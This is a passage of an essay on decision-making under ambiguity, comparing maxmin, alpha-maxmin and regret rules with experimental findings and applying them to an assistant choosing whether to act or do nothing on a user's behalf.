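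Alpha-maxmin allows the same person to be ambiguity-averse in one case and ambiguity-seeking in another. If she thinks any composition of either urn is possible and gives the worst case a weight of 0.6, her matching probability for a single colour is 40% in both urns. That is below the 50% benchmark for one urn but well above the 10% benchmark for the other. Maxmin would make it 0% in both. An assistant that always assumes the worst would therefore misrepresent a user who likes long shots with unknown odds.

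The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues provides a rough measure of this kind. People who bet on white, which had a known 49% chance, presumably have matching probabilities of at most 49% for both green and yellow. When no coin toss was on offer, 58% of those who had watched both videos chose white, compared with 27% of those who had watched only the video with Raiffa's argument. The groups were small, and neither figure clearly differs from the 45% among people who had watched no video, but 27% and 58% are far apart. A designer who surveyed users would therefore have to decide which explanation to give them beforehand.

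Kuzmics and colleagues treat the choices people made after both videos as the best guide to what they want on reflection. From these choices, they estimate that at least 23% of people choose in ways that no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows, at most 35% are ambiguity averse in the standard sense, and the rest choose consistently with expected utility. Of the people who were not offered a coin toss, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those who were offered one.

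The way researchers pay participants can also hide ambiguity aversion. In many experiments, participants answer several questions and are paid for one picked at random. A participant can then hedge by betting on black in one question and on white in another. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) estimates that about half of ambiguity-averse participants hedge in this way, which can make them look ambiguity-neutral.

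Researchers have measured attitudes to ordinary risk more often, but Clatterbuck and colleagues find that the detailed results vary between people, contexts and methods. In one set of experiments, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse and 6% to 15% liked risk. They also report that hypothetical choices are a poor guide to choices with real stakes. A questionnaire may therefore show that users differ without giving a reliable value of α for any of them.

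### Doing nothing is also a choice

The value of inaction can be ambiguous too, although designers often treat it as the safe option. Suppose a supplier's offer to the user expires tonight, and the assistant can pay a small fee to extend it. Nobody can reach the user, and the evidence only narrows the probability that she wants the deal to between 10% and 90%.

| Option | If she wants the deal | If she doesn't | Lowest expected utility |
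| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the offer | 6 | −3 | −2.1 |
| Do nothing | −8 | 0 | −7.2 |

Under maxmin, the assistant should extend the offer. But the designer might have measured utilities relative to doing nothing, as in the off-switch game, where switching off always has a utility of 0. Extending the offer is then worth 14 if she wants the deal and −3 if she doesn't, and its lowest expected utility is −1.3. Doing nothing is worth 0, so maxmin now recommends letting the offer expire.

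The new scale describes the same preferences under each hypothesis, but it assumes that the user is equally well off under both if the assistant does nothing. With inaction fixed at 0, an assistant that uses maxmin never acts if acting is worse than doing nothing under some distribution in its set, however much she might gain under the others. On either scale, extending the offer has the higher expected utility if the probability that she wants the deal exceeds 3/17 (about 18%). The highest expected regret is 2.7 for extending the offer and 12.6 for doing nothing.
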